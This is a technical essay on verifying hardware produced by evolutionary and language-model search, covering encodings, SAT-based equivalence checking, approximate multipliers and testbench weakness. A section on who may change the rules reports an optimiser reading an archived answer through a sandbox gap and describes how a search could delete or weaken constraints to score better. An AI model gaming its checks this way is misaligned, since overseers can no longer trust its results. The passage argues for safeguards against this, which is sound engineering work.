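An encoding that can't express a forbidden design guarantees that the search never produces one, and it takes little extra computation because there is nothing to reject. The usual CGP encoding rules out feedback loops in this way. *CKTFORMALIZER* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to RTL by having a language model write circuits in a language whose compiler rejects certain faults, such as adding an 8-bit signal to a 16-bit one.

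The guarantee covers only what the language describes. In one run, a divider and a memory buffer passed the compiler's checks but failed in simulation. The divider timed out, and the buffer signalled incorrectly whether it was full. The guarantee also depends on the compiler, since a bug in the compiler could break a rule that the original description obeyed.

Encodings exclude good designs as well as bad ones. CGP's encoding would have ruled out every circuit with a feedback loop, which Thompson's search allowed. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project met this problem on a larger scale. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's system, in which a 3D printer made each evolved skeleton and a robot arm clipped on wheels, joints and sensors. The printer built upwards from a flat plate, so every robot had a flat underside, and the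 search couldn't vary the part that matters most on uneven ground. The space left for new shapes around the central unit was only about 75 mm wide.

Power imposed further limits. Each cable had a resistance of about 1 ohm, and the voltage along a limb could drop by no more than 2 volts. In a limb with two joints, the current for the outer joint passes through both cables. If the inner joint draws $I_1$ amperes and the outer one $I_2$, the rule is

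$$I_1 + 2I_2 \le 2$$

A limb whose joints draw 1.0 and 0.5 amperes just passes, but one whose joints both draw 1.0 ampere fails. A program can check this before anyone prints a part.

Angus and colleagues first tried filtering, which gave unbuildable robots the lowest score and no chance of offspring. Filtering discarded a large proportion of the robots, cut off many lines of descent and let a few families take over. They also tried repair, in which a program altered each unbuildable robot until the equipment could make it, for instance by removing loose pieces of plastic. More variety survived, but a small mutation could have no effect or a very large one, which made good designs hard to refine.

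Putting the rules into the encoding might have avoided both problems. Angus and colleagues cite an earlier project that encoded the building sequence, and 96% of its 500 robots were feasible. They warn that encodings that produce easily built robots tend to allow fewer shapes. One of their own rules had a similar effect. They gave every skeleton a ring-shaped base so that there was always somewhere to attach parts, and the search then produced many flat, ring-shaped robots.

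The team had more success when they changed the hardware. Joints briefly draw a large current when they start to move, and a power budget that allowed for this would have ruled out most limbs. They added a programmable limiter to each joint, so joints that needed less force could take a smaller share of the budget. This widened the range of robots they could build without a stronger power supply.

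When the encoding can't capture a rule, the optimiser can check candidates against it during the search. Jain and colleagues tested whether this is better than checking only at the end. They ran the same random mutations from 20 starting populations and ranked the results by simulated cost. When the optimiser reserved half of the surviving places for designs with valid certificates, 515 of the 10,120 new designs had a valid certificate, compared with none when it reserved no places.

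They then looked for new certificates for the 9,399 controllers from the unchecked search that passed a basic stability test, and found two. Other kinds of certificate might have worked for more of them. Still, a check at the end of the search would have rejected almost every controller, and nobody could have predicted this from the simulated scores. This was one docking problem and one type of certificate, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere.

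*Constraint-aware Optimization in Auto-Tuning* (2026) reports a milder benefit in auto-tuning, the automatic choice of settings that make a program run fast. On one test problem, every algorithm did better when it took the constraints into account. Without them, three of the algorithms performed similarly to random search for the first half of the run.

Checking every candidate is practical only if the check is quick. The exact checks for docking took milliseconds, whereas measuring emissions in a shielded room could take hours. Slow checks have to be saved for the few designs left at the end of the search.

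Engineers also need a final check of the rules that the search has already enforced, because several programs transform a circuit between the search and the factory. Xiong and colleagues put designs that had passed simulation through layout, a check against the manufacturing design rules, and a comparison of the layout with the circuit. Between 95.4% and 100% got through, depending on the benchmark, so nearly one in twenty failed on the worst benchmark.

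The most efficient arrangement is probably to build simple structural rules into the encoding, run quick checks on every candidate, and run both the quick and slow checks on the finished layout. Telling a language model about the rules does not replace any of these steps. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (2025) describes a search whose prompt can, for example, forbid floating-point arithmetic in code for the core of an operating system, but the model may still write code that breaks the rule. A good prompt saves time by making valid candidates more common, but a separate check is still needed to determine which ones pass.

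### Behaviour nobody thought to forbid

Engineers can enforce only the rules that somebody has written, and nobody can show that a list of forbidden behaviours is complete. The experimenters behind the evolved radios had guarded against mains hum but had no rule against picking up radio waves. They could have added one afterwards, but the next run might have found another signal to pick up.

One answer is to list what the design may do and forbid everything else. This works well for digital logic if engineers have a trusted original, as they did when AlphaEvolve rewrote a circuit for Google's TPU. They can then require the new circuit to produce the same outputs as the original for every allowed input, and they can often prove that it does with a SAT solver. This requirement rules out any wrong output, including those nobody anticipated.

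But the list covers only what the model represents, so a circuit with perfect outputs may still overheat or interfere with a radio. For many tasks, such as filtering images or steering a robot through an unfamiliar room, nobody could write the list. Even a complete proof doesn't solve this problem. Jain and colleagues note that their proof checker can't check intent, so people have to review the statement being proved and the assumptions behind it.

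Engineers who restrict a design's physical connections don't need to foresee every unwanted signal it might depend on, because a circuit can't use a signal that doesn't reach it. They can shield the circuit, give it a separate power supply and disconnect any component it doesn't need. How well this works depends on the quality of the isolation. For example, a filtered mains supply did not protect the evolved oscillators from the soldering iron on the next bench.

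A clock imposes a similar restriction inside a chip. It can also exclude good designs, as it did with the evolved robot controller. That loss is often worth accepting in a product that many people depend on, because the restriction makes the designer's model accurate and the proofs based on it more believable.

The third approach is to state an operating envelope and guarantee nothing outside it. For Thompson's tone discriminator, an accurate specification would give the temperature range between the two points at which it began to make errors. To get a circuit with a wider envelope, Thompson and colleagues suggest varying the supply voltage as well as the temperature during scoring. They also suggest shifting or rotating the circuit on the chip, so that it can't come to depend on the peculiarities of one spot.

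An envelope, however, lists only the conditions that engineers know from experience to matter. It is mainly useful for showing testers where to look and users what they must control.

Together, these measures leave a much smaller gap than a list of prohibitions does. The remaining danger is an effect that gets past the isolation, occurs within the envelope and involves something missing from the specification. The gap is likely to be smallest for clocked digital logic, where engineers have long experience of making chips behave like their models. It is larger for analogue circuits and machines, whose function is their physical behaviour.

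### Who may change the rules

Rules sometimes have to change, because a proof can fail when somebody has mistranslated the requirement as well as when the design is wrong. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) describes a system that uses failed proofs to revise the RTL, the specification and the set of properties together. This can correct a faulty property, but a program that can revise both the design and the property can also remove a failure by weakening the property.

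An optimiser must not have that power over constitutional constraints. In the earlier example, the circuit with an area of 60 loses only because a rule excludes it. If the optimiser can delete that rule, deleting it is the quickest way to a better score. This requires no intention to cheat, because the optimiser can try the deletion like any other mutation and keep whatever scores best.

Written instructions are not enough to prevent this. *ADAPT for Science* (2026) gives its language model a list of "non-negotiable" constraints, including keeping the evaluator's interface, leaving private data alone and never extending the search budget. These rules are sensible, but the surrounding system must also make them impossible to break. In the docking experiments, one optimiser read an archived answer because its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran, allowed it to. Jain and colleagues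 concluded that the method must include isolating the program that proposes designs.

Language models can still help to judge candidates if they can't overrule a failed check. *PRECEPT* (2026) evolves a library of security principles for AI systems that write software. Fixed code applies the acceptance test to each revision, and language models may reject a revision that passes but can't accept one that fails. The same arrangement would suit hardware, where a model's review of a design could add to the required checks but never replace them.

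A limit can also shift without anyone editing it. The circuit optimiser built by Xiong and colleagues compares each new version with the best one so far on area, power, timing and number of cells. It accepts the new version if at least one of these improves by enough and none gets worse by more than a set tolerance. Because each accepted version becomes the new basis for comparison, a tolerance of 1% could let power rise by about 10% over ten accepted changes. This is reasonable for quantities that engineers are willing to trade off, but a power limit that every design must satisfy has to be a fixed number.

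The people responsible for the specification and for safety should approve any change to a rule. The engineers running the search or a language model can propose changes but should not approve them. An engineer who has gone months without finding a design that satisfies the rules has an incentive to relax whichever rule is in the way. Each change also needs a written reason and a new version number, and the checker has to retest the surviving designs because they may break the new rules.

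The rules and the checker should be in files that the search can't write to. It is harder to decide whether the search should be able to read them. Feedback on which rule a candidate broke helps the search find designs that follow the rules, but the more information it gets about the checker, the easier it becomes to pass the check without meeting the requirement. Reviewers can guard against this by withholding some of the final tests from the search. If a design will keep evolving in service, the rules and the checker must still be kept where the evolving part can't change them.

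## How can an evolved digital circuit be proved correct?

An evolved circuit can be proved to match a trusted original even if nobody understands why its gates are there, because the proof treats the circuit as a collection of gates.

The simplest way to prove a circuit correct is to test every input. A multiplier for two 2-bit numbers has only 16 input combinations, and one for two 8-bit numbers has 65,536. For two 16-bit numbers there are about 4.3 billion, and for two 32-bit numbers about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A program that tested a billion combinations per second would need nearly 600 years to check one candidate 32-bit multiplier, and an evolutionary search may go through hundreds of thousands of candidates.

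### From two circuits to one formula

Equivalence checking can prove an evolved circuit correct without trying the inputs one by one. It compares the candidate with a golden reference, a trusted design that defines the correct outputs. A program connects both circuits to the same inputs and joins each pair of corresponding outputs with an exclusive-or gate, which gives 1 only when the two differ. An OR gate then combines the results into a single output. Engineers call the combined circuit a miter, and it outputs 1 exactly when the candidate and the reference disagree, so the candidate is correct if no input produces a 1.

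Nobody manufactures the miter. It exists only so that a program can translate it into a logical formula, and Vasicek and Sekanina (2011), in *Formal Verification of Candidate Solutions for Post-Synthesis Evolutionary Optimization in Evolvable Hardware*, describe how. Each input and each gate's output becomes a variable that is either true or false. Each gate becomes a few short clauses that rule out impossible combinations. For an AND gate with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and output $y$, the clauses are

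$$(y \lor \lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2)\ \land\ (\lnot y \lor x_1)\ \land\ (\lnot y \lor x_2)$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". The first clause rules out an output of 0 when both inputs are 1. The other two rule out an output of 1 when either input is 0. After writing clauses for every gate in the miter, the program adds one that requires the miter's output to be 1. A circuit with $k$ inputs and $n$ gates needs $k + n$ variables, so the formula grows in step with the circuit and doesn't double with each new input.

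A SAT solver then searches for values that satisfy every clause. If it finds some, the values of the input variables form a counterexample, an input for which the candidate is wrong. Anyone can confirm this by simulating that one input. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the two circuits agree on every input. The solver may also reach its time or memory limit before deciding. The candidate could then be right or wrong, so a search that must return only correct circuits can't accept it.

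Proving a circuit correct usually takes longer than proving it wrong, because one bad input is enough to reject it, while a proof of correctness has to rule out every possible bad input. The formula may be short, but no known method solves every such formula quickly.

An older approach converts both circuits into binary decision diagrams, graphs whose standard form is the same for any two circuits that compute the same function. But Vasicek and Sekanina note that the graph for a multiplier always grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

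### A multiplier that gets one product wrong

A 2-bit multiplier takes two numbers from 0 to 3, with bits $a_1a_0$ and $b_1b_0$, and produces a 4-bit product. An ordinary version uses eight gates. Four AND gates multiply each bit of one number by each bit of the other, and the other four gates add the results, including any carry.

Suppose an optimiser replaces one exclusive-or gate with an OR gate and deletes the three gates that deal with the carry. Five gates remain, and the outputs are

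$$p_0 = a_0 b_0, \qquad p_1 = a_1b_0 \lor a_0b_1, \qquad p_2 = a_1b_1, \qquad p_3 = 0$$

The change matters only when $a_1b_0$ and $a_0b_1$ are both 1, which requires all four input bits to be 1. The circuit is therefore correct for 15 of the 16 inputs, but for 3 × 3 it returns 7 (binary 0111) instead of 9 (binary 1001). Three of the four output bits differ, so the miter's output is 1, and the solver returns 3 × 3 as a counterexample.

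In an approximate circuit, an error this small may be acceptable, and engineers have to decide how large an error to allow. Češka, Matyáš and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Verifiability-Driven Strategy for Evolutionary Approximation of Arithmetic Circuits*, use the worst-case absolute error, defined as

$$\text{WCAE}(G,C) = \max_{x}\frac{|\text{int}(f_G(x)) - \text{int}(f_C(x))|}{2^m - 1}$$

Here $f_G(x)$ and $f_C(x)$ are the outputs of the golden reference $G$ and the candidate $C$ for input $x$, "int" converts the output bits to a whole number, and $m$ is the number of output bits. The denominator is the largest number that $m$ bits can represent. For the 2-bit multiplier, the largest error is 2 and the denominator is 15, so the worst-case error is 2/15, or 13.3%.

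To check an error bound, the program replaces the exclusive-or gates in the miter with a subtractor and a comparator, so that the miter outputs 1 only when the difference between the two results exceeds the limit.

| Requirement | Largest difference allowed | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equivalence | 0 | Counterexample: 3 × 3 |
| Error of at most 10% | 1.5, so in practice 1 | Counterexample: 3 × 3 |
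| Error of at most 15% | 2.25, so in practice 2 | Proof that no input exceeds the limit |

The worst-case error doesn't depend on how often errors happen. A multiplier that was off by 2 for all 16 inputs would also have a worst-case error of 13.3%. The solver can't calculate an error rate either, because it only determines whether at least one input exceeds the error limit. Češka and colleagues explain that calculating the average error or error probability requires a method that counts the inputs, such as a binary decision diagram.

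### Putting the proof inside the search

Vasicek and Sekanina put the solver into the fitness function, so it checks every candidate, not just the final design. In 2011, most fitness functions for digital circuits tested every combination of input values, which limited evolution to circuits with about 10 to 20 inputs.

The search began with a working circuit from a conventional synthesis tool, a program that turns a logic function into gates. This circuit was both the golden reference and the first parent. If the solver proved a mutated copy equivalent to the reference, the copy's score was its number of gates, and lower scores were better. Any other copy got the worst possible score.

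Vasicek and Sekanina compared the solver's running time with that of a well-optimised program that tried every combination of inputs. They used parity circuits, which report whether an odd number of their inputs are 1. With 12 inputs, the solver took 0.35 milliseconds per candidate and the exhaustive program took 0.04. With 24 inputs, the solver took 0.9 milliseconds and the exhaustive program took 139.

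They also saved time by leaving out of the miter any output that the latest mutation couldn't have affected, since those outputs had already passed the check in the parent. Together with a shorter way of writing NOT gates, this made the checks between 1.4 and 3.4 times faster on four larger circuits. One of these has 45 inputs and 1,408 gates. Trying every combination of its inputs would take 35 trillion tests, but the solver took about 16 milliseconds per candidate on average.

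In 12-hour runs, the search removed 17% to 58% of the gates from 11 standard benchmark circuits that the synthesis tool had already optimised. The reported average reduction is 37.8%, although the paper's figures for the individual circuits average about 33%. The 1,408-gate circuit shrank to 990 gates in the best run. The conventional tools were much faster, but rerunning them on their own output soon stopped helping.

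Heavier mutation made each check on this circuit faster but the search less effective. With one changed gene per candidate, a check took about 16 milliseconds, and the average final circuit had 1,269 gates in a shorter experiment. With 20 changed genes, a check took about 7 milliseconds, but the final circuit had 1,399 gates. Most of the heavily mutated circuits were badly broken, so the solver rejected them quickly.

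### Favouring circuits that are quick to prove

Vasicek and Sekanina warned that their method could perform badly on multipliers, because the solver's work grows enormously as the numbers get longer. Češka and colleagues had this problem when evolving approximate multipliers. The solver might check one 16-bit design in less than a second but need several minutes for another that looked almost the same. Circuits that were slow to check usually had offspring that were also slow to check, and the search made little further progress if it adopted such a circuit as its parent.

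Their remedy was to limit the solver's effort on each candidate. With an error bound $T$ and an effort limit $L$, the score to be minimised is

$$f(C) = \begin{cases}\text{size}(C) & \text{if the solver proves } \text{WCAE}(G,C)\le T \text{ within } L\\ \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The size is the total area of the gates, taken from a table with one value per gate type. The optimiser calls the solver only if the candidate is no larger than the best circuit so far. The limit rejects some circuits that meet the error bound, so the search can miss a good design, but it can't accept one that exceeds the bound. The reference stays the same throughout, so errors can't build up from one generation to the next.

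Češka and colleagues measure the solver's effort in backtracks, which happen when it undoes a guess about a variable. They limit the number of backtracks that involve any one variable. They chose this over a time limit because it reflects the structure of the circuit.

No single backtrack limit suited every circuit. After one hour on 16-bit multipliers with an error bound of 0.1%, a limit of 100 backtracks had reduced the median circuit to 37.7% of its original size, compared with 86.2% for a limit of 20,000. Dividers needed more effort to prove, and the higher limit worked better for them. After six hours on 23-bit dividers with the same error bound, the median circuit was 61.4% of its original size with the limit of 20,000 and 66.5% with the limit of 100.

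The adaptive method therefore changes the limit during the run, keeping it between 500 and 15,000 backtracks. In one of the two best versions, the optimiser counts the improvements over 5,000 generations. If there were none, it raises the limit by a set fraction so that the solver can accept circuits that are harder to prove. If there was more than one, it lowers the limit, and a fourth improvement triggers this immediately, before the 5,000 generations are over. The limit tends to stay low at first, while the search is removing obviously unnecessary gates, and to rise when progress slows.

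Češka and colleagues tested more than 70 combinations of circuit, error bound and running time, with 50 runs of each, starting from circuits with 1,023 to 4,336 gates. The adaptive method's median circuits were on average about 6% larger than those of whichever method did best on each problem. The best fixed limit was about 14% worse. In six hours, the adaptive method reduced a 24-bit multiplier with 3,520 gates to 16% of its size with an error bound of 0.1%. They report that it can also produce 32-bit approximate multipliers, while earlier methods with guaranteed bounds had stopped at around 12 bits.

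### Four levels of accuracy in one circuit

Each of these approximate circuits has a single error bound. In *CircuitsDNA*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2026) evolved a multiplier for neural networks that has four accuracy modes. A 2-bit signal can switch the mode while the multiplier runs. The most accurate mode uses all 8 bits of both inputs, and the others use fewer bits of one input. In one variant, the error limits for the four modes are 0.1%, 1%, 2.5% and 5.5%.

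All four modes share the same gates, so a mutation that saves area in one mode can break the limit in another. The miter subtracts the candidate's output from the reference's and compares the difference with all four limits, and the mode signal selects the comparison that applies. The miter's single output signals a violation in any mode, so one run of the solver can check all four modes.

Qi and colleagues divide the error by the largest correct output, whereas Češka and colleagues divide it by the largest number the output bits can express. For signed 8-bit numbers, the largest product is −128 × −128 = 16,384, so an error of 128 counts as 0.78% by the first formula and about 0.2% by the second. The choice of formula can change whether a circuit passes. The 2-bit multiplier that met the 15% bound above would fail it by Qi and colleagues' formula, which gives an error of 2/9, or 22.2%.

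The search minimises area and adds a large penalty if any mode exceeds its limit. It uses six kinds of mutation, such as deleting a gate, changing its type or rewiring an input. Whenever a mutation leads to a proven improvement, the search makes that kind more likely, but keeps a minimum probability for the others. Gate deletions soon made up about a third of all mutations. In ten paired comparisons, the search reached the same area up to 1.33 times faster than it did with fixed probabilities.

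CircuitsDNA also limits the solver's time, but when time runs out, it moves the candidate to a separate queue instead of rejecting it. Other processors then test the candidate on every possible input while the search continues. Passing this test is as conclusive as a solver's proof.

This made a large difference for 8-bit multipliers. With time limits between 0.05 and 0.2 seconds, fewer than 1% of the solver's runs ended without a decision, but those candidates made up 81–87% of the circuits that passed. A search that gave them the worst score would have lost most of its good candidates. With a limit of half a second, the solver decided every 8-bit case by itself, but it passed no 16-bit circuits. The comparison with the simpler method somewhat favors CircuitsDNA, because it had 32 extra processes for the exhaustive checks.

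Exhaustive checks are practical only for short numbers. A 16-bit multiplier has 4.3 billion input pairs, which a fast computer can check for a few candidates. For a 32-bit multiplier, the search would have to use a solver with a limit, as Češka and colleagues did.

Qi and colleagues defined nine variants with different error limits and ran the search 100 times for each, at about 20 minutes per run. The area of the final circuit varied widely between runs. Seven of the nine selected circuits were smaller than an exact multiplier. The other two had to be exact in their most accurate mode, and the extra logic for switching modes made them slightly larger.

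The variant with the largest saving had an error limit of 1% in its most accurate mode and 12% in its least accurate one. In the least accurate mode, with inputs recorded from a neural network, its area multiplied by its power was 56% lower than for the exact multiplier. Its area was 27% lower, which implies that its power was about 40% lower. Across the designs, switching from the most accurate mode to the least accurate reduced the product of area and power by only 10–17%, which means much of the saving was present in every mode.

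The largest saving was 93% when the simulated circuits received every possible pair of inputs. Qi and colleagues consider 56% more relevant to deployment, because the exhaustive test produces switching patterns that rarely occur in a neural network.

They obtained the areas by synthesising the circuits for a 28-nanometre process from the chip manufacturer TSMC, and the power figures by simulation. They do not report manufacturing a chip. They also evolved 12-bit and 16-bit multipliers, but only with the most accurate mode, and they did only three runs at 16 bits.

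The error limit applies to each multiplication, so it doesn't guarantee that a neural network built from these multipliers will work well. A network adds up many products, so errors in the same direction accumulate. For example, adding 1,000 copies of 3 × 3 from the faulty 2-bit multiplier would give 7,000 instead of 9,000. Qi and colleagues therefore measured the accuracy of whole networks after a short period of retraining. A small network for recognising handwritten digits lost only 0.1 percentage points with an error limit of 5.5%. ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier, lost about 1.4 points with a limit of 0.1%. Both comparisons are with the original networks in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so part of the loss may come from the switch to 8-bit numbers.

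### The circuit in Google's TPU

Little has been published about the arithmetic circuit that AlphaEvolve rewrote for Google's TPU. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement, the circuit performs part of the chip's matrix multiplication, and the rewrite removed unnecessary bits from its Verilog code. The rewrite had to pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still worked before Google integrated it into the chip's design. By Google's account, the synthesis tools that process the Verilog later in the design flow independently found the same saving. The case shows that an evolved change could get through a production process, but it isn't evidence that AlphaEvolve found something the usual tools would have missed.

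Google DeepMind made a stronger claim in 2026, quoting its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as describing a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it directly into the silicon of its next-generation TPUs. The company doesn't state whether this is the circuit from 2025. Dean may mean a later design, since removing unnecessary bits, as in the 2025 circuit, sounds routine. Google Cloud adds only that AlphaEvolve discovered more efficient arithmetic circuits for these chips.

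Google has not published the circuit, the code before and after the change, or measurements of the finished chip. It also has not explained how the circuit was verified. "Robust verification methods" could mean a complete equivalence proof, extensive simulation or both. An equivalence proof would have been the natural choice because a working original existed.

It would also help to know why the bits were unnecessary. If they could never affect the output, a proof would cover every possible input. If they mattered only for inputs that the rest of the chip never supplies, the proof would have to assume those inputs never occur. The new circuit could then fail if engineers reused it in a different chip where the original would have worked.

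### Circuits with memory

The multipliers above are combinational circuits, whose outputs depend only on their current inputs. Most chips also contain sequential circuits, which store information from one clock cycle to the next. A sequential circuit that responds correctly to an input once may therefore respond incorrectly to the same input later.

Engineers can turn a sequential circuit into a combinational one by unrolling it, which means making a copy for each clock cycle and feeding the values stored at the end of one copy into the next. Unrolling ten cycles makes the circuit about ten times as large, and the miter compares the outputs of the candidate and the reference in every copy. If the solver finds no difference, it has proved that the two agree for every sequence of inputs over those ten cycles, from the stated starting state.

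This proof is bounded, so it doesn't apply to later cycles. Suppose a timer should raise an alarm after 1,000 cycles, but the evolved version never does. It would pass any check that stopped before the thousandth cycle. Raising the bound makes the formula larger and harder to solve, and a device that runs for years at a billion cycles per second will always run past the bound.

Induction can extend the proof to every cycle. Engineers first show that the two circuits start in matching states. They then show that any two matching states produce the same outputs for every input and lead to another pair of matching states. The hard part is defining which states match. If the search changed only the logic between the memory elements, each element still has a counterpart in the reference, and two states match if the counterparts hold equal values. The check is then no harder than for a combinational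 circuit. This is a good reason to stop the search from rearranging the memory unless the possible savings are large. If the search does rearrange it, engineers have to work out how the old and new states correspond, or use a tool that can.

*FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a bounded check to correct RTL written by language models. The golden reference is a C program, which chip companies often use to specify arithmetic units. The system splits the program into functions, and a language model writes a hardware module for each one. A tool then checks each module against its function. If it finds a counterexample, another model uses it to try to repair the code. Li and colleagues prefer this to relying on a testbench, which may miss rare cases.

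For a sequential module, a language model works out how many clock cycles the hardware needs to produce its result, and the tool compares the outputs after that many cycles. This suits an arithmetic unit that always takes the same number of cycles and whose next calculation isn't affected by anything left in its memory. Controllers rarely meet these conditions, and Li and colleagues have left complex control logic for later work.

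They ran the system 20 times on each module. Many first attempts failed, but most modules passed after at most 20 rounds of repair, including parts of a design with more than 1,000 lines of RTL. Their system repairs a single design rather than a population, but counterexamples could help an evolutionary search too. The optimiser could save each one and test later candidates against it before calling the solver.

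In FormalRTL, the language model that writes the hardware also writes the file that sets which inputs the checking tool allows and which outputs it compares. If that file wrongly assumed that an input is always 0, the tool could pass a faulty module. For a production chip, this file belongs with the rules that the search can't edit.

### What a proof leaves out

An equivalence proof carries over any mistake in the golden reference. For example, if a machine uses the bits 11 to mean −1, as computers commonly do for signed numbers, the product of 11 and 11 should be 1. A reference that treats its inputs as unsigned would instead multiply 3 by 3 and return 9. The solver would correctly prove that an evolved circuit returning 9 is equivalent to the reference, but the machine would still get the wrong answer.

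The proof also relies on the software that builds the miter, translates it and solves the formula. Vasicek and Sekanina reverse the rule in one sentence, writing that the formula is satisfiable if the circuits are equivalent, although the procedure they then describe is right. The same mistake in a program would make it accept every wrong circuit and reject every correct one. Engineers can guard against this by testing the checker on circuits with known faults. Many SAT solvers can also write out their proofs for a simpler program to check, although that doesn't protect against a badly built miter.

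A formula made of true and false values doesn't represent delays. If a signal reaches the next stage too late, the circuit gives a wrong answer even though its logic is correct. Engineers check for this with separate timing software, which adds up the delays along each path and compares the total with the clock period. The result depends partly on wire length, so it isn't final until they have placed the gates on the chip and routed the connections between them. Vasicek and Sekanina left both steps out of their study and minimised only the number of gates.

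Power also needs a separate check. Češka and colleagues use the total area of the gates as a rough guide to power during the search, but actual consumption depends on how often the gates switch, which depends on the data.

The formula also assumes that every component behaves like an ideal gate. This was untrue of Thompson's tone discriminator, so a proof about its Boolean functions would have done little to predict its behaviour. In ordinary clocked chips, engineers choose components, voltages and spacing so that the assumption holds, but extreme temperatures, a poor power supply or radiation can still make it false.

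Finally, proving a design correct does not rule out defects in individual chips. Suppose the design of an exact 2-bit multiplier has been proved correct, but a defect in one chip holds the highest output bit at 0. That chip will return 1 for 3 × 3 instead of 9. Manufacturers therefore still have to test every chip for defects.

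## How much does passing a test suite show?

An equivalence proof needs a golden reference (a trusted design to compare against) and a solver that can complete the proof, and many designs lack one or the other. A controller that an optimiser generates from a page of requirements has no such reference, and a solver may run out of time on a large multiplier. Engineers then rely on a testbench, a program that feeds chosen inputs to a simulated circuit and checks the outputs. A failure means that something is wrong with the circuit or the test, but a pass shows only that the circuit gave acceptable outputs for the inputs tried.

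### The chance of missing a rare fault

Suppose a multiplier for two 16-bit numbers gives the wrong product for exactly one of its 2³² input pairs. If each test picks a pair at random, the chance that $N$ tests include the bad pair is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - 2^{-32}\right)^N$$

With 100 million random tests, the chance of finding the fault is about 2.3%, so the faulty multiplier will almost certainly pass. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 12.9 billion random tests. That is three times as many as testing every input pair once, because random selection repeats some pairs and misses others.

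By the same calculation, if $N$ random tests all pass, engineers can be 95% confident that the circuit fails on fewer than about $3/N$ of its inputs. After 100 million passes, a 16-bit multiplier could still give wrong answers for more than 100 input pairs. Even one such pair could matter, because a chip that did a billion multiplications a second on random inputs would produce a wrong answer about every four seconds.

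Engineers therefore add tests for inputs where they expect mistakes, such as zero, the largest number and the most negative one. Testing the largest number would expose the five-gate multiplier described earlier, which is wrong only for 3 × 3. But engineers choose these inputs from experience with faults in human designs. An optimiser may delete a gate anywhere, so the resulting errors may not be near the values engineers test.

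Circuits with memory are even harder to test, because a fault may depend on a sequence of inputs. A circuit with eight input wires can receive about 10²⁴ different sequences in ten clock cycles. Some faults appear only in a state that random inputs rarely produce, such as when a buffer is full and one more item arrives.

### Why optimisation makes weak tests worse

An optimiser tests thousands of circuits and keeps the passing candidate that scores best. Suppose 1,000 candidates pass a testbench, of which 980 are correct and 20 omit a function that the tests never exercise. An engineer who picked a passing candidate at random would have a 2% chance of getting a wrong one. But omitting the function saves gates, so those 20 are the smallest of the 1,000, and an optimiser that chooses the smallest circuit will always pick a wrong one.

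The five-gate multiplier has this advantage because it is three gates smaller than the ordinary version. If a testbench tried 10 of the 16 possible inputs, chosen at random, the five-gate version would pass 37.5% of the time, and a search for the smallest circuit would then select it over the ordinary one.

A longer search makes this more likely. Suppose a search produces $M$ wrong candidates that would outscore every correct one, and the testbench passes each of them with probability $\varepsilon$. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

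$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^M$$

If each wrong design has a 0.1% chance of passing ($\varepsilon = 0.001$), the chance that at least one passes is 63% among 1,000 wrong designs and over 99.9% among 10,000. A testbench that is good enough for one engineer's design can therefore be almost useless in a search.

Each real candidate inherits most of its circuit from a parent, so candidates aren't independent and the exact figures are unreliable. Also, once a wrong candidate passes and becomes a parent, its descendants lack the same function, and the rest of the search goes toward improving a faulty circuit.

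### Running the logic without checking it

Engineers often judge a testbench by its coverage, the share of a design's lines, branches or signal changes that the tests exercise. Low coverage reveals untested logic, but high coverage is less informative because a testbench can run every line of a design without checking any output against the right answer.

Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025), in *NotSoTiny*, measured how much difference this makes. They took designs from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme in which many people share one chip-manufacturing run. They removed one module from each design and asked language models to rebuild it from the surrounding code. They ran three models' versions through the projects' own testbenches, and used equivalence checking to compare 11 models' versions with the original modules.

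Between 95% and 97% of the modules that were valid Verilog passed their testbenches. Under equivalence checking, the best model matched the original in only 23.4% of tasks, although 86.8% of its modules were valid. About a quarter of its valid modules therefore passed this stricter check.

Weak testbenches explain much of the gap. The median testbench exercised about 67% of the design and contained a single assertion. Only about 26% had both more than one assertion and at least 80% coverage, so in many projects the tests could hardly have detected a wrong output.

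The gap probably exaggerates the number of useless modules, though. The models had no written specification and had to infer each module's function from the code around it, so some mismatches may have been reasonable guesses. Equivalence tools can also fail to match two correct circuits. When Ghorab and colleagues checked each original module against itself, only 1,114 of 3,062 tasks worked with their standard procedure, and they dropped the rest. Even on the tasks they kept, the tool could have failed to match a correct rewrite with an unfamiliar structure. The check can also be too lenient, because it covers only 30 clock cycles.

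Newer language models would probably match more of the originals, but that wouldn't make the testbenches better. A chip company's tests are likely to be stronger than those of an educational project. Still, when a testbench passes nearly everything that compiles, a pass is almost no evidence that the module is correct.

### Testing the tests

Mutation testing measures directly how well a testbench detects faults. Engineers take a design that passes, make many copies with one small fault in each, and run the testbench on every copy. Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and a testbench "kills" a mutant by failing it. The kill rate is

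$$\text{kill rate} = \frac{\text{mutants that fail the tests}}{\text{mutants created} - \text{mutants that do not compile}}$$

Unlike the mutations in an evolutionary search, these are meant to fail. Suppose the testbench for the exclusive-or circuit tries every input combination except 1 and 1. A mutant that computes AND fails the tests, but one that computes OR passes because it differs from exclusive-or only on the missing combination. Engineers can see from this that they need to add a test for 1 and 1.

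In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) applied this method to RTLLM, a widely used set of 50 tasks for language models that write RTL. Each task comes with a reference design and a testbench. Bhadra's program introduced faults such as reversed comparisons, inverted outputs and missing assignments. It first ran each testbench on the intact reference design, and 46 of the 50 designs passed. One of the others, a divider, failed because it gave a wrong answer for 123 ÷ 123. Bhadra didn't check this failure in a second simulator.

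The testbenches for the 46 designs killed 440 of 775 mutants and missed 320, while the other 15 ran out of time. The median kill rate was 74.0%. Of the 46 testbenches, 33 fell below the 95% minimum that Bhadra had set, and the other 13 killed every mutant. The results were worse for the more complex designs. The median kill rate was 61.4% in the third of designs with the most mutants, compared with 100% in the third with the fewest.

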